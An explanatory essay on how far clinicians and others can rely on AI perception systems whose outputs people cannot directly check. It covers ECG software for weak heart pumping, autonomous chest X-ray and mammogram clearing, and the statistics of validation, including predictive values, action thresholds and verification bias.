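# Relying on machine perception that people cannot check

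## What it means that people cannot check a machine's perception

A perception system is a sensor together with the software that turns its signal into a statement about the world. Many such systems do work that a person could do more slowly, such as reading number plates or counting cells on a slide, and anyone who doubts an answer can look at the picture. Other systems report things that people cannot see. Software now uses an ordinary electrocardiogram to estimate whether a heart pumps weakly, a normal-looking mammogram to estimate whether a woman will develop cancer, and echoes in steel to estimate whether a closed weld has a hidden crack. Hospitals, factories and governments then have to decide how far to act on a statement that nobody can verify by looking.

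*Diagnosis and treatment of new heart failure with reduced ejection fraction* (Harmon, Witt and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical case. A 41-year-old man came to a clinic with severe swelling and shortness of breath. His electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin, showed a fast rhythm, some extra beats and a "nonspecific" abnormality, meaning one that points to no particular disease. A body scan suggested cirrhosis of the liver. A neural network from the Mayo Clinic then processed two of his ECGs and both times gave a probability of about 98% that his ejection fraction was low. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, and in most healthy people it is above 50%. An ultrasound scan the next day measured his at 41%, and an MRI scan measured it at 34%. He received treatment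 for heart failure, and four months later his ejection fraction was 55%.

Blood tests had already made the doctors suspect heart failure when they opened the AI dashboard. The Mayo Clinic and two of the authors may also earn money from licences on the technology. The confirming tests also disagree with each other. If "low" means 40% or less, the cut-off in a later version of the software, the 98% was a false alarm according to the ultrasound but correct according to the MRI. Anyone checking the machine therefore has to choose a reference standard, which is the independent test, outcome or measurement they treat as the truth.

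### Four situations

The phrase "people cannot check it" covers four situations. In the first, a person may be able to see the sign the machine detected once someone points it out. In the second, no person can see the sign, but another test can show within days whether the machine was right. In the third, only a later outcome can show this. In the fourth, nobody ever learns the truth about the individual case.

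Software sometimes flags a sign that people can also see. According to The Star's *Doctors thought it was asthma. AI flagged a serious heart problem* (2026), a New York emergency room sent Louie Quiros, a 45-year-old security guard, home with asthma medicine in February 2025. EchoNext, a program that researchers were running on every ECG in that hospital system, flagged his. An ultrasound a week later showed that his heart was pumping out 10% of its blood with each beat, and he went on to have a transplant. The ECG was plainly abnormal, and Roxana Mehran, president of the American College of Cardiology, said that a cardiologist in a quiet office would have ordered the ultrasound. The software helped because the busy emergency room had not given the ECG enough attention. His case is weak evidence of how such programs affect the average patient, however. In the 2026 review *Emerging Artificial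 Intelligence Tools*, randomized trials of these programs show earlier detection but no fall in deaths. People can also easily check some findings in remote sensing. If software reports a new clearing in a forest, an analyst with the coordinates and a sharp enough image can check the report by looking.

Rechecking a disagreement between a machine and people can also show that the people were wrong. *Human-Curated Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Health Data* (Boman, 2023) describes a program that outlined the adrenal glands in CT scans. Its outlines mostly overlapped well with those of radiologists, but in some scans they did not overlap at all. Another radiologist reviewed those scans and found that the main cause was a bug in the radiologists' drawing tool, which swapped left and right. In some scans, the program's outlines were better than the radiologists' outlines used to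 judge it.

People usually cannot see the sign of low ejection fraction (weak pumping of the heart) in an ECG, but an ultrasound can quickly check for the condition. *Physicians and Machine-Learning Algorithm Performance in Predicting Left-Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2022) found that physicians could predict weak pumping from the ECG to some extent, though the algorithm did better. *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction* (Hughes, Somani and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A model with five standard ECG measurements reached 0.86, one with 555 measurements reached 0.92, and deep learning on the raw trace reached 0.94. So most of the supposedly invisible signal is in ordinary measurements, although no cardiologist combines 555 of them in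 their head. Crop type is a similar case in remote sensing. A person cannot tell from a coarse satellite image whether a field holds maize or sorghum, but can drive there and look.

A prediction can't be checked until the outcome is known. Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, linked ECGs from a Swedish region to death certificates and trained a model to predict sudden cardiac death within a year. They describe a 75-year-old woman who had episodes of a dangerous heart rhythm but a normal ejection fraction and clear coronary arteries. She died suddenly while waiting for an implanted defibrillator, and the model would have flagged an ECG from a routine visit months earlier. An ultrasound can check a claim about the heart's pumping strength, but it could not have checked this prediction. Her death doesn't prove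 the model right either. About 7 in 100 ECGs in the model's high-risk group precede a sudden cardiac death within the year, so most flagged patients survive the year, and the 7% figure can be checked only against outcomes for the whole group. Doctors' own readings offer little guidance on such questions. The 2024 review *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role in Diagnosing Heart Failure* cites a model that predicted death within a year with an AUC of 0.85 even among 45,285 patients whose ECGs doctors had judged normal. Predictions that an industrial pump will fail also have to be checked against outcomes, but an operator who replaces the pump in time will never see whether it would have failed.

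Some cases can never be checked. When a person dies suddenly outside hospital, the cause is hard to know, and a death certificate may record a stroke as a heart death. In a Taiwanese emergency department, research staff reviewed 257 cardiac arrests using medical records and family interviews, and attributed 96 of them to a disturbed heart rhythm. Few health systems investigate deaths that thoroughly. Conditions that come and go are hard to rule out. The 2026 guide *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* describes a network that identifies patients with intermittent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from an ECG recorded while the rhythm is normal. Monitoring can confirm the network's finding if it catches an episode, but two weeks without one does not show that the finding was wrong. In remote sensing, the cases that cannot be confirmed are often the reason for using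 the system, since satellites can cover war zones and remote districts that no survey team can enter. Error rates for such cases have to be estimated with statistical methods that treat the true answer as unobserved.

People can also learn to see a sign after a model has detected it. Obermeyer and colleagues paired their model with a second one that draws artificial ECGs, and used it to find out what high-risk traces look like. They found a feature of the waveform that they call easily visible and that, to their knowledge, nobody had described before. A cardiologist can now look for this feature, but still cannot check on the day of the ECG whether the patient will die.

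### What the data alone can settle

Economists increasingly use AI to turn text and images into variables. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, call a quantity "U-measurable" if someone can obtain it from the unstructured data U (the text, image or trace) alone. Whether a newspaper article expresses uncertainty about economic policy is U-measurable because a careful reader with a rubric needs only the article. Crop type in a coarse satellite image and household consumption behind a pattern of night-time lights are not U-measurable, because an annotator would need information that the images don't contain.

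Whether people can check a machine's perception depends on both the quantity being judged and the data available, so it is not quite the same as whether they can see a sign. A radiologist can settle a dispute about the outline of an adrenal gland from the CT scan alone. Quiros's abnormal trace was visible too, but nobody could have read the figure of 10% off it. Pierre Elias, the cardiologist who led the development of EchoNext, told the newspaper that many ECGs are abnormal and that an ultrasound for every one of them would probably bankrupt healthcare. Agreement between a doctor and a machine about a visible sign therefore does not confirm the underlying condition.

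Checking U-measurable quantities mostly takes effort, because competent people can label a random sample of one's own data. For other quantities, someone has to collect measurements in the world, and Dell and Rambachan warn against relying on the true values that already exist. Some nearly always do, because otherwise nobody could have trained the model, but they usually come from another region, period or population. Regions without ground measurements are often poorer, more isolated or more dangerous than the regions that have them, so a good score on held-back data from the training regions may not carry over to the places where the system will be used.

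### Why people trusted older instruments

Relying on signals that no human sense can pick up is nothing new. Nobody can see temperature. To make a mercury thermometer, a maker put the glass tube in melting ice and marked the level, put it in the steam of boiling water and marked it again, and divided the distance between the marks. This is calibration in the instrument-maker's sense: adjustment against a known standard. It worked because anyone could reproduce the ice and the steam, and because mercury expands nearly evenly with heat, so that the marks in between meant something. (Early makers did face a circle, since testing whether mercury expands evenly seems to require a thermometer. They got out of it slowly, by comparing instruments of different construction.)

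Ultrasonic inspection of metal has a more explicit theory. A probe sends a pulse into the steel, a crack reflects part of it, and the depth of the crack is

depth = speed of sound × time until the echo ÷ 2

Sound travels through steel at roughly 5,900 metres per second, so an echo that returns after 10 microseconds came from about 3 centimetres down. Inspectors check their equipment on a steel block with holes drilled at known depths. Radar uses the same formula with the speed of light, and engineers test it on metal targets whose size and distance they know.

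The test block alone would justify trusting readings only for holes like the ones in the block. Understanding the physics justifies trusting readings at depths between the holes and in other pieces of steel, and it also helps the inspector recognize when not to trust them. For instance, the inspector knows that sound moves more slowly in hot steel, and so can correct for temperature before anything has gone wrong.

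### What a learned system changes

EchoNext's developers instead collected more than one million pairs of ECGs and heart ultrasounds from over 230,000 patients, according to the 2026 study *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. Training software adjusted the network's internal numbers until its output for each ECG came close to what the paired ultrasound had shown. Nobody wrote an equation relating the voltage on the skin to the state of the heart muscle. Dell and Rambachan point out that inspecting the internal numbers generally does not reveal the rule the network follows.

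People can still have good reason to trust a system whose perception they cannot check. Many people use thermometers without knowing any physics, and a large, well-chosen set of comparisons is good evidence whatever produced the answers. But without a theory of which differences matter, people cannot assume that the results extend to new cases, since any difference between a new case and the examples might matter.

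The maker of such a system can respond by restricting which inputs it accepts. Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested a commercial version of the Mayo Clinic network on 16,000 patient records from four American institutions. They left out patients whose heartbeat came from a pacemaker, because the original training data had none. The software then rejected another 2,040 ECGs, 1,719 of them because of how the recording machine had filtered the signal, which a cardiologist would hardly consider a reason to refuse to read an ECG.

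The contrast with physical instruments is a matter of degree. Dell and Rambachan note that there is more reason to expect a system's error rates to hold in a new place when the thing of interest physically produces the signal, as burning crops produce the smoke that a satellite detects. Night-time lights are tied much more loosely to household consumption. The ECG is somewhere between the two. Heart muscle generates the signal, so there must be a physical route by which weak muscle alters the trace, though nobody used it to build the rule. Obermeyer and colleagues have begun to work backwards from their new waveform sign to a hypothesis about its mechanism, but they call their tests of it preliminary.

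### Counting errors in 1,000 cases

Without a theory, the argument for a learned system rests on counts of how often it is right, and a few standard measures summarize them. Carter and colleagues used ultrasound as the reference standard and defined a low ejection fraction as 40% or less. Among the 13,960 patients whose ECGs the software accepted, 7.9% had one. Scaled to 1,000 patients and rounded, their results look like this:

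| | Low by ultrasound | Not low by ultrasound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags | 67 | 151 | 218 |
| Software does not flag | 12 | 770 | 782 |
| Total | 79 | 921 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Here it is 67 of 79, or about 85%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, which is 770 of 921, or about 84%. A patient who has just been flagged will care more about the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. That is only 67 of 218, or about 31%, so more than two in three flags are false alarms.

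People without a weak heart outnumber those with one by almost twelve to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false flags than true ones. The share of false flags grows as the condition becomes rarer. If only 10 people in 1,000 had a weak heart, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the software would flag about 8 of them along with some 162 people without the condition, and the positive predictive value would fall to 5%. The patients in the study had all had an ultrasound as part of normal care, so in most cases a doctor had presumably seen some reason to order one. The condition is likely to be rarer among people with no such reason, and the positive predictive value would then be lower than 31%.

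The table also leaves out the ECGs for which the software gave no result. When Carter and colleagues counted each of these as a wrong answer, sensitivity dropped from 84.5% to 76.5%. Anumana, the company behind the product, paid for the study but took no part in the data analysis.

Calibration of probabilities, unlike calibration of an instrument, means agreement between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The 41-year-old man's 98% cannot be right or wrong on its own. If 100 patients receive that figure, about 98 of them should turn out to have a low ejection fraction. If only 60 do, the system is overconfident, even though it may still rank the sicker patients above the healthier ones and so keep a high AUC. This issue does not arise when Carter and colleagues' device is in use, because American rules allow this class of device to report only a yes or a no. A system that does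 report probabilities may need to be recalibrated in each new setting. The transportability study recalibrated a version of EchoNext for a different set of hospital records.

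## Deciding how much may depend on the output

An error rate alone cannot show whether a system is good enough. A program that misses 15% of weak hearts may be welcome in a clinic that would not otherwise screen for them, but unacceptable in one that would use its results to cancel ultrasounds. So before any testing, the people responsible should write down what the output is meant to show, who will act on it, and what would keep a wrong output from causing harm.

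The U.S. FDA's 2018 *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* makes a usefully narrow claim for IDx-DR, an eye-screening program. The program detects "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) in adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It uses pictures from one model of camera. The FDA warns patients not to rely on it for any other disease.

Oxipit makes ChestLink, a program that reports normal chest X-rays. In *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, Oxipit writes that the program "has to be sure that the patient is healthy without any doubt". No X-ray can show that. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may still need a CT scan after a normal chest X-ray. The program can report at most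 that the image shows no abnormality, so someone who knows the patient has to decide what to do next.

### Four roles

The harm that a wrong output can do depends mostly on the role people give it. The table lists four roles, ordered from least to most reliance on the system.

| Role | Example | If the system misses a case | If it raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a second test | Software flags an ECG and a doctor orders an ultrasound | The patient gets the same care as without the software | Someone has a needless test |
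| Ordering a queue | Software moves suspicious X-rays to the top of a radiologist's list | The patient waits longer than without the software | Other patients wait longer |
| Rule-out use | Software reports a mammogram as normal and no radiologist reads it | Nobody looks until symptoms appear or the next screening is due | A radiologist reads a normal image, as before |
| Acting without a person | An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock | Nothing happens, and nobody else is watching | The patient gets a needless shock |

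Rule-out use means letting the system clear a case without human review or further testing. One system can have different roles for different outputs. For example, a patient with a positive result from IDx-DR goes to an eye specialist, who examines the retina, while a patient with a negative result is not seen by a specialist. Marketing for such products usually uses "autonomous" to mean rule-out use, but none of the image-reading systems below treats patients.

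The role of an output can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK had waited more than 30 days for a report. In a queue that long, giving an X-ray low priority comes close to clearing it. Similarly, if doctors stop ordering ultrasounds for patients whom the ECG software did not flag, then software meant to prompt a second test is being used to rule out disease.

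*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses two studies that gave similar software opposite roles. In a French study, software reread mammograms that radiologists had already called normal or benign, so it could only add a check. A Norwegian study used 30,724 examinations to simulate a programme in which software read first and passed only the high-risk examinations to a radiologist. This would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

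### The action threshold

When a system reports a probability, a short calculation shows how high it has to be before acting is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the condition is present, B the benefit of acting when it is, and H the harm of acting when it is not. Both are relative to doing nothing, and both use the same unit. Then

expected gain from acting = p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is positive when p × (H + B) is greater than H, so the rule is to act when

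p > H / (H + B)

Suppose the software gives a patient a 20% chance of a weak heart. An unnecessary ultrasound takes some time and money, while a necessary one leads to treatment. If the benefit is ten times the harm (H = 1, B = 10), the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so the scan is justified. An irreversible treatment might instead hurt a healthy patient as much as it would help a sick one. Then H = B and the threshold is 50%, so 20% is far too low. The scan also updates the probability, which may be well above 50% or close to zero by the time the doctor must decide on treatment.

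The ratio B/H is the number of needless actions someone will accept for each needed one, which is easier to argue about than a percentage. A clinic that scans everyone above 9% accepts up to ten needless scans per weak heart found. A patient may want the clinic to accept more than ten, while a hospital with one ultrasound machine may want fewer. They can use the formula to identify the number they disagree about, but not to decide what it should be.

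Many devices report only yes or no, which means the maker has already chosen the cut-off. The positive predictive value then takes the place of p. In Carter and colleagues' study, 31% of flagged patients and 1.5% of unflagged ones had a low ejection fraction, so a clinic with a 9% threshold should scan the first group but not the second. Where only 10 people in 1,000 have the condition, the positive predictive value drops to 5%, which is below the threshold, so a flag no longer justifies a scan.

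All of this assumes the probabilities remain accurate where the clinic uses them. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that did well on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service. When researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new cases differed enough from the old ones that the cut-off needed recalibration.

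### Why clearing is harder to oversee than flagging

The follow-up test usually reveals a false flag by finding nothing, but a wrongly cleared case gets no follow-up test. If the cancer appears two years later, perhaps at another hospital, somebody has to go back to the old image to discover the error. Nash and colleagues add that once no radiologist reports the image, hospitals lose their usual audits, which look for discrepancies between radiologists' reports. They suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared X-rays.

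*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how many cancers could go unnoticed if nobody read the examinations that software tags as normal. Software from the Berlin company Vara tagged 262,055 of 461,818 German screening examinations as normal. Radiologists still read the tagged examinations and found 45 cancers, 1.6% of all the cancers detected in the study. A random sample of 1,000 tagged examinations would most likely have contained none of them.

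The true number is probably higher, since radiologists miss cancers too, and the study does not yet have the two to three years of follow-up that would reveal them. The tag may also have made radiologists less careful. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations when at least one of them used the viewer that displays the software's results, and 25 among 107,164 when neither did. This is weak evidence, because the numbers are small and the radiologists chose when to use the viewer.

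The threshold formula applies here as well, with reading the image as the action. The radiologists found one cancer per 5,800 or so tagged examinations, so dropping the reading makes sense only if finding one cancer is worth less than avoiding about 5,800 needless double readings and the callbacks they lead to. At the average of 39 seconds per reading that Eisemann and colleagues measured, the readings take roughly 125 hours of radiologists' time. About 67 women without cancer are also called back for further tests. A programme short of radiologists might accept that trade. But one in 5,800 is an average, and the threshold should apply to the examinations that only just qualified as normal, which are presumably riskier than the rest.

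Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% when everything was read. But a separate function of the software, which alerts radiologists when they pass a highly suspicious image as normal, led to 204 of the cancer diagnoses. A programme can use these alerts and still read every examination, so the higher detection rate is not a strong argument for leaving images unread. That case has to rest on the work saved and the false alarms avoided.

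Summary figures can make software look safer for clearing cases than it is. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that are free of the condition, and it is high whenever the condition is rare. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites an emergency department where software had a negative predictive value of 99.7% for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Only 4 of the 346 X-rays showed one, and the software missed one of the four. Clearing all 346 without looking at them would have given a value of 98.8%.

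A miss rate also depends on which X-rays are counted. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial program on 63,083 X-rays at five British hospital sites in a silent trial, which had no effect on care. They found 31 clinically significant misses and report the rate as 0.05% of all X-rays. But the program called only 12,422 of the X-rays normal, and among those the rate was one in 400. The second rate is more relevant to patients if nobody will read the X-rays that the program calls normal.

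### Systems that decide without a human reader

IDx-DR was the first of these. According to Retinal Physician, a primary care doctor uploads the pictures and, if they are good enough, receives one of two results. An FDA official said at the time that about half of patients with diabetes do not see their eye doctor every year. Without the program, those patients would often get no examination at all, which makes its misses easier to accept. A patient with a negative result has still not been checked for any other eye disease. The FDA has since cleared other systems of this kind, including AEYE-DS. According to FDA records republished by Innolitics, AEYE-DS had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91% in a study of 531 people, against required minimums of 82% and 87%.

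ChestLink received its European certificate in 2022 in Class IIb, the second-highest of the EU's four risk classes for medical devices. It signs off only the X-rays it rates as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. Sectra's current product listing, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, restricts it to adults and recommends it for departments that already use a semi-autonomous version. Oxipit describes three stages of introduction: a test on the hospital's old images, a period in which staff monitor preliminary reports, and then reporting without a radiologist. The last stage is currently illegal in the UK because a human operator has to sign every report.

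AuntMinnie reports a Danish test of the AI program ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, the program caught 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays and missed one that the researchers classed as critical. It caught 99.8% of the critical X-rays, while radiologists had caught 93.5% in their original reports. A program set to miss so few abnormal X-rays also clears fewer normal ones. Nash and colleagues cite specificities of 28% to 67% for programs set to a sensitivity above 99%, so radiologists would still need to read between a third and nearly three quarters of the normal X-rays.

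Radiologists disagree about whether this is enough. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* reports a December 2025 debate in which Saurabh Jha pointed out that no pathologist rechecks an automated white blood cell count. Eun Kyoung Hong wanted zero hallucination, consistent performance on all findings and a clear legal framework before AI reads chest x-rays autonomously. Jha's comparison is only partly fair, because a laboratory can test its analyser every morning with a control sample of known cell count, but nobody can make one for every way in which a chest can be abnormal.

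In September 2026 Vara announced a Class IIb European certificate for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. Vara says the certificate is the first of its kind for breast imaging. VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), which reproduces the press release, adds that at least one radiologist reads each of the remaining examinations, compared with the two currently used in German screening. The software is for organised population screening, not for women who come with symptoms. Vara does not expect programmes to adopt it immediately, because adoption depends on national guidelines.

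The certificate also depends on a monitoring system called ATMON, which returns a site to full human reading when the equipment, the cancer detection rate or other signals move outside set limits. The detection rate is not very sensitive to wrongly cleared cases. If nobody had read the tagged examinations in Eisemann and colleagues' study, the programme would have missed those 45 cancers, but the detection rate for the whole study would have fallen by only 1.6%, which is hard to tell from chance.

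Vara has not said which notified body (an organisation that assesses devices for the European market) examined the product, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The article also says that the study by Eisemann and colleagues, which Vara presents as its main evidence, tested software as an aid to double reading. Bunk, one of the study's lead authors, is Vara's chief technology officer. The study's count of missed cancers helps in assessing rule-out use, but a human read every participant's mammograms.

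### Choosing the sensor

Designers sometimes have to choose between a sensor whose signal people can check and a more accurate one whose signal they cannot. The standard ECG is designed for people to read. The machine filters the trace so that it looks clean, and it derives twelve views of the heart from ten electrodes, few enough for a doctor to learn to read. Software doesn't need a signal that people can read, so it might do better with unfiltered voltages or a hundred electrodes. Studies from before modern neural networks found that 80-lead ECGs detected more heart attacks than the usual 12-lead ones. Driverless cars already use more streams of sensor data than a person could steer by at once. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses.

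For prompting a second test, the more accurate sensor is usually the better choice, because the second test will check every flag. That reason doesn't apply to rule-out use. Eisemann and colleagues could count 45 cancers among the tagged examinations because radiologists can read mammograms. If nobody could read the sensor's output, finding those cancers would have required giving more than a quarter of a million women another kind of test, or waiting years. A new sensor also starts without an archive. EchoNext's developers had a million ECGs with matching ultrasounds because hospitals had recorded the same kind of trace for decades. A technician can also see a loose electrode on an ordinary ECG, but probably not in a hundred channels of raw voltage.

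People can sometimes test a signal they cannot interpret. They don't drive by lidar, but if a lidar reading puts a wall 20 metres away, they can check it with a tape measure. This lets them separate faults in the sensor from faults in the software that interprets its signal. Designers can also keep a readable signal alongside the new one, for instance by including the ten standard electrodes among the hundred. The doctor can then check a familiar trace for a bad recording or an obvious abnormality. But if the software has found something in the other ninety electrodes, a normal-looking trace does not show that the software is wrong.

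## Checking against a second test or a later outcome

An ultrasound can show within days whether a model was right that a patient has a weak heart, but checking a prediction about whether cancer will appear within five years requires waiting for the outcome.

### Ultrasound as the truth for an ECG

Three randomized trials have tested the effects of giving doctors the output of software that checks ECGs for signs of a low ejection fraction. Each trial used ultrasound to determine whether a patient had the condition, and defined "low" as about 50% or less.

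Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, report the largest of the three, the EAGLE trial. They randomly assigned 120 American primary care teams to see the software's results or to work as usual. According to *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, the software processed every patient's ECG, including those of the comparison group. Doctors in the software group got an email for each flagged patient, suggesting an ultrasound. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* adds that they got further emails if they neither ordered the ultrasound nor explained why not.

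Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, studied inpatients treated by doctors who were not cardiologists at a Taiwanese hospital. In the software group, doctors saw an on-screen alert when the software flagged a patient. Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population*, studied pregnant and recently pregnant women at six hospitals in Nigeria, which has the highest reported rate of heart weakness around childbirth. They tested software for the standard 12-lead ECG and for a digital stethoscope that records heart sounds and a short, simple ECG.

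| Trial | Patients | Time allowed for a diagnosis | New diagnoses with software | New diagnoses without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | 22,641 | 90 days | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 13,631 | 30 days | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Adedinsewo and colleagues, stethoscope | 1,195 | Up to 18 months | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| Adedinsewo and colleagues, 12-lead ECG | The same 1,195 | Up to 18 months | 3.4% | 2.0% |

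Chance could explain the difference in the last row. The software also had an advantage in the Nigerian trial that it would not have in ordinary care. Every woman in the software group had an ultrasound at the start, while women in the comparison group had one only if a doctor ordered it, and some may have had to pay for it. Adedinsewo and colleagues reduced this advantage by counting a diagnosis in the software group only if the software had flagged the woman. Still, every woman flagged at the first visit got an ultrasound, whereas only half of the flagged patients in EAGLE did.

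The Taiwanese result has a different weakness, because the trial's design changed after it was registered. Tsai and colleagues had registered a trial of 84,000 patients at several centres, with an ejection fraction of 35% or less within 90 days as the main outcome. The trial they reported used one hospital, a cut-off of 50% and a limit of 30 days, and they updated the registry in October 2024, more than a year after the study period ended. They disclose the change and give clinical reasons for it. The higher cut-off matters because, by their counts, each group had 18 patients with an ejection fraction of 30% or less, and all 33 of the extra diagnoses in the software group were of milder weakness, between 31% and 50%.

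*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined the three trials, which had 37,467 participants in total. Patients in the software groups were 1.36 times as likely to get a new diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.64), or about one extra diagnosis for every 204 patients screened. The total number of ultrasounds hardly changed in the two trials where doctors decided whom to scan.

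Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of the main result as high in the text of their paper but low in its table. Their reasons support the lower rating: doctors knew which patients had software results, and the trials defined and timed the diagnosis differently. Two of the three trials also used software derived from the same Mayo Clinic model.

The reported range for the positive predictive value, from about 20% to 34%, mixes two calculations. The 34% comes from the trial in Taiwan, where 79 of the 231 flagged patients who had an ultrasound had a low ejection fraction. The 20% is the share of all flagged patients in EAGLE's software group who got a diagnosis, though half of the flagged patients never had an ultrasound. Among those who did, the share was about 39%, which is higher than the comparable 34% in Taiwan.

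### Diagnoses and deaths

Finding more weak hearts helps patients only if they then live longer or feel better. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to test whether they do. Tsai and colleagues did count deaths within 30 days and found almost no difference, 4.3% with the software and 4.5% without. They could hardly have detected a benefit, because saving 3 of the 33 extra patients through earlier treatment would have lowered the death rate among the 6,840 people in the software group by only 0.04 percentage points.

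In the Nigerian trial, 12 women died in the software group and 3 in the comparison group. Five of the 12 deaths were from heart disease, as were all three in the comparison group. Adedinsewo and colleagues suggest that they may have heard about a larger share of the deaths in the software group, because those women and their families had more contact with the study staff. Nigeria has no national death register, so the staff relied on hospital records and telephone calls. From the records, they found four deaths in the software group and two in the comparison group. From the calls, they learned of eight more in the software group and one more in the comparison group, which fits the explanation but does not prove it. The trial does not support the idea that screening saved lives.

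One large trial did find fewer deaths, but its software had a different task. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes alerts for hospital patients whose ECGs suggested a high risk of dying from any cause. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, 3.6% of the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the other group. Most of the difference was among patients the software had rated high risk.

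No second test could have confirmed one of those alerts on the day it appeared. The trial instead compared death rates between groups, which does not require knowing whether any single alert was correct. But this comparison tests the software and the doctors' reaction together. The software may have picked out the right patients, or any warning might have made doctors look more closely. A third group, with the same number of warnings about randomly chosen patients, would separate the two explanations, though an ethics committee might object.

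### When the flag decides who gets tested

EAGLE's emails made flagged patients more likely to have an ultrasound. Such software is meant to do this, but it makes a simple calculation of accuracy from only the tested patients unreliable. This error is called verification bias, and it arises when a system's own output influences which cases get the reference test.

Suppose 200 people in 10,000 have a condition, and software detects it with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Doctors then give the reference test to half of the people it flags and 5% of the people it doesn't flag.

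| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| All unflagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Flagged and tested | 80 | 490 | 570 |
| Unflagged and tested | 2 | 441 | 443 |

A researcher who has only the last two rows sees 82 true cases, of which the software flagged 80, and concludes that its sensitivity is 98%. Those rows also include 931 people without the condition, of whom the software left 441 unflagged, so the researcher concludes that its specificity is 47%. The sensitivity figure is far too high because most of the cases the software missed never had the test, and the specificity figure is far too low because most of the people it correctly cleared never had the test either.

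The remedy is to divide each count by the share of its group that was tested:

flagged: 80 ÷ 0.5 = 160 and 490 ÷ 0.5 = 980

unflagged: 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 and 441 ÷ 0.05 = 8,820

The tested people now represent everyone with the same software result, so each tested flagged person counts twice and each tested unflagged person counts 20 times. This weighting returns the sensitivity to 160 of 200, or 80%, and the specificity to 8,820 of 9,800, or 90%.

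The corrected sensitivity is imprecise because the estimate of 40 missed cases is based on only two people. If doctors choose unflagged people for testing at random, they will pick none of the 40 about one time in eight, and the corrected sensitivity will be 100%. If they pick four, it will be 67%. To include 20 of the missed cases, they would need to test about 4,430 unflagged people.

The correction also assumes that the tested people in each group are typical of that group. Doctors rarely choose whom to test at random, and hiding the software's output from them doesn't remove the problem. Tsai and colleagues published counts for a comparison group in which the software ran but doctors never saw the results. The doctors still ordered ultrasounds for 43% of the patients the software had flagged and only 14% of the others, presumably because the flagged patients also looked sicker.

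Of the 71 patients in that group whose ultrasound showed a low ejection fraction, the software had flagged 50, an apparent sensitivity of 70%. Weighting raises the 50 to about 118 and the 21 missed cases to about 146, which lowers the sensitivity to 45%. That is probably too low. If doctors scanned the unflagged patients who seemed most ill, a low ejection fraction would have been less common among the unflagged patients they didn't scan. In the extreme case where none of those unscanned patients had one, the number of missed cases stays at 21 and the sensitivity is 85%. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how many of the more than 5,000 people who had no ultrasound had a low ejection fraction.

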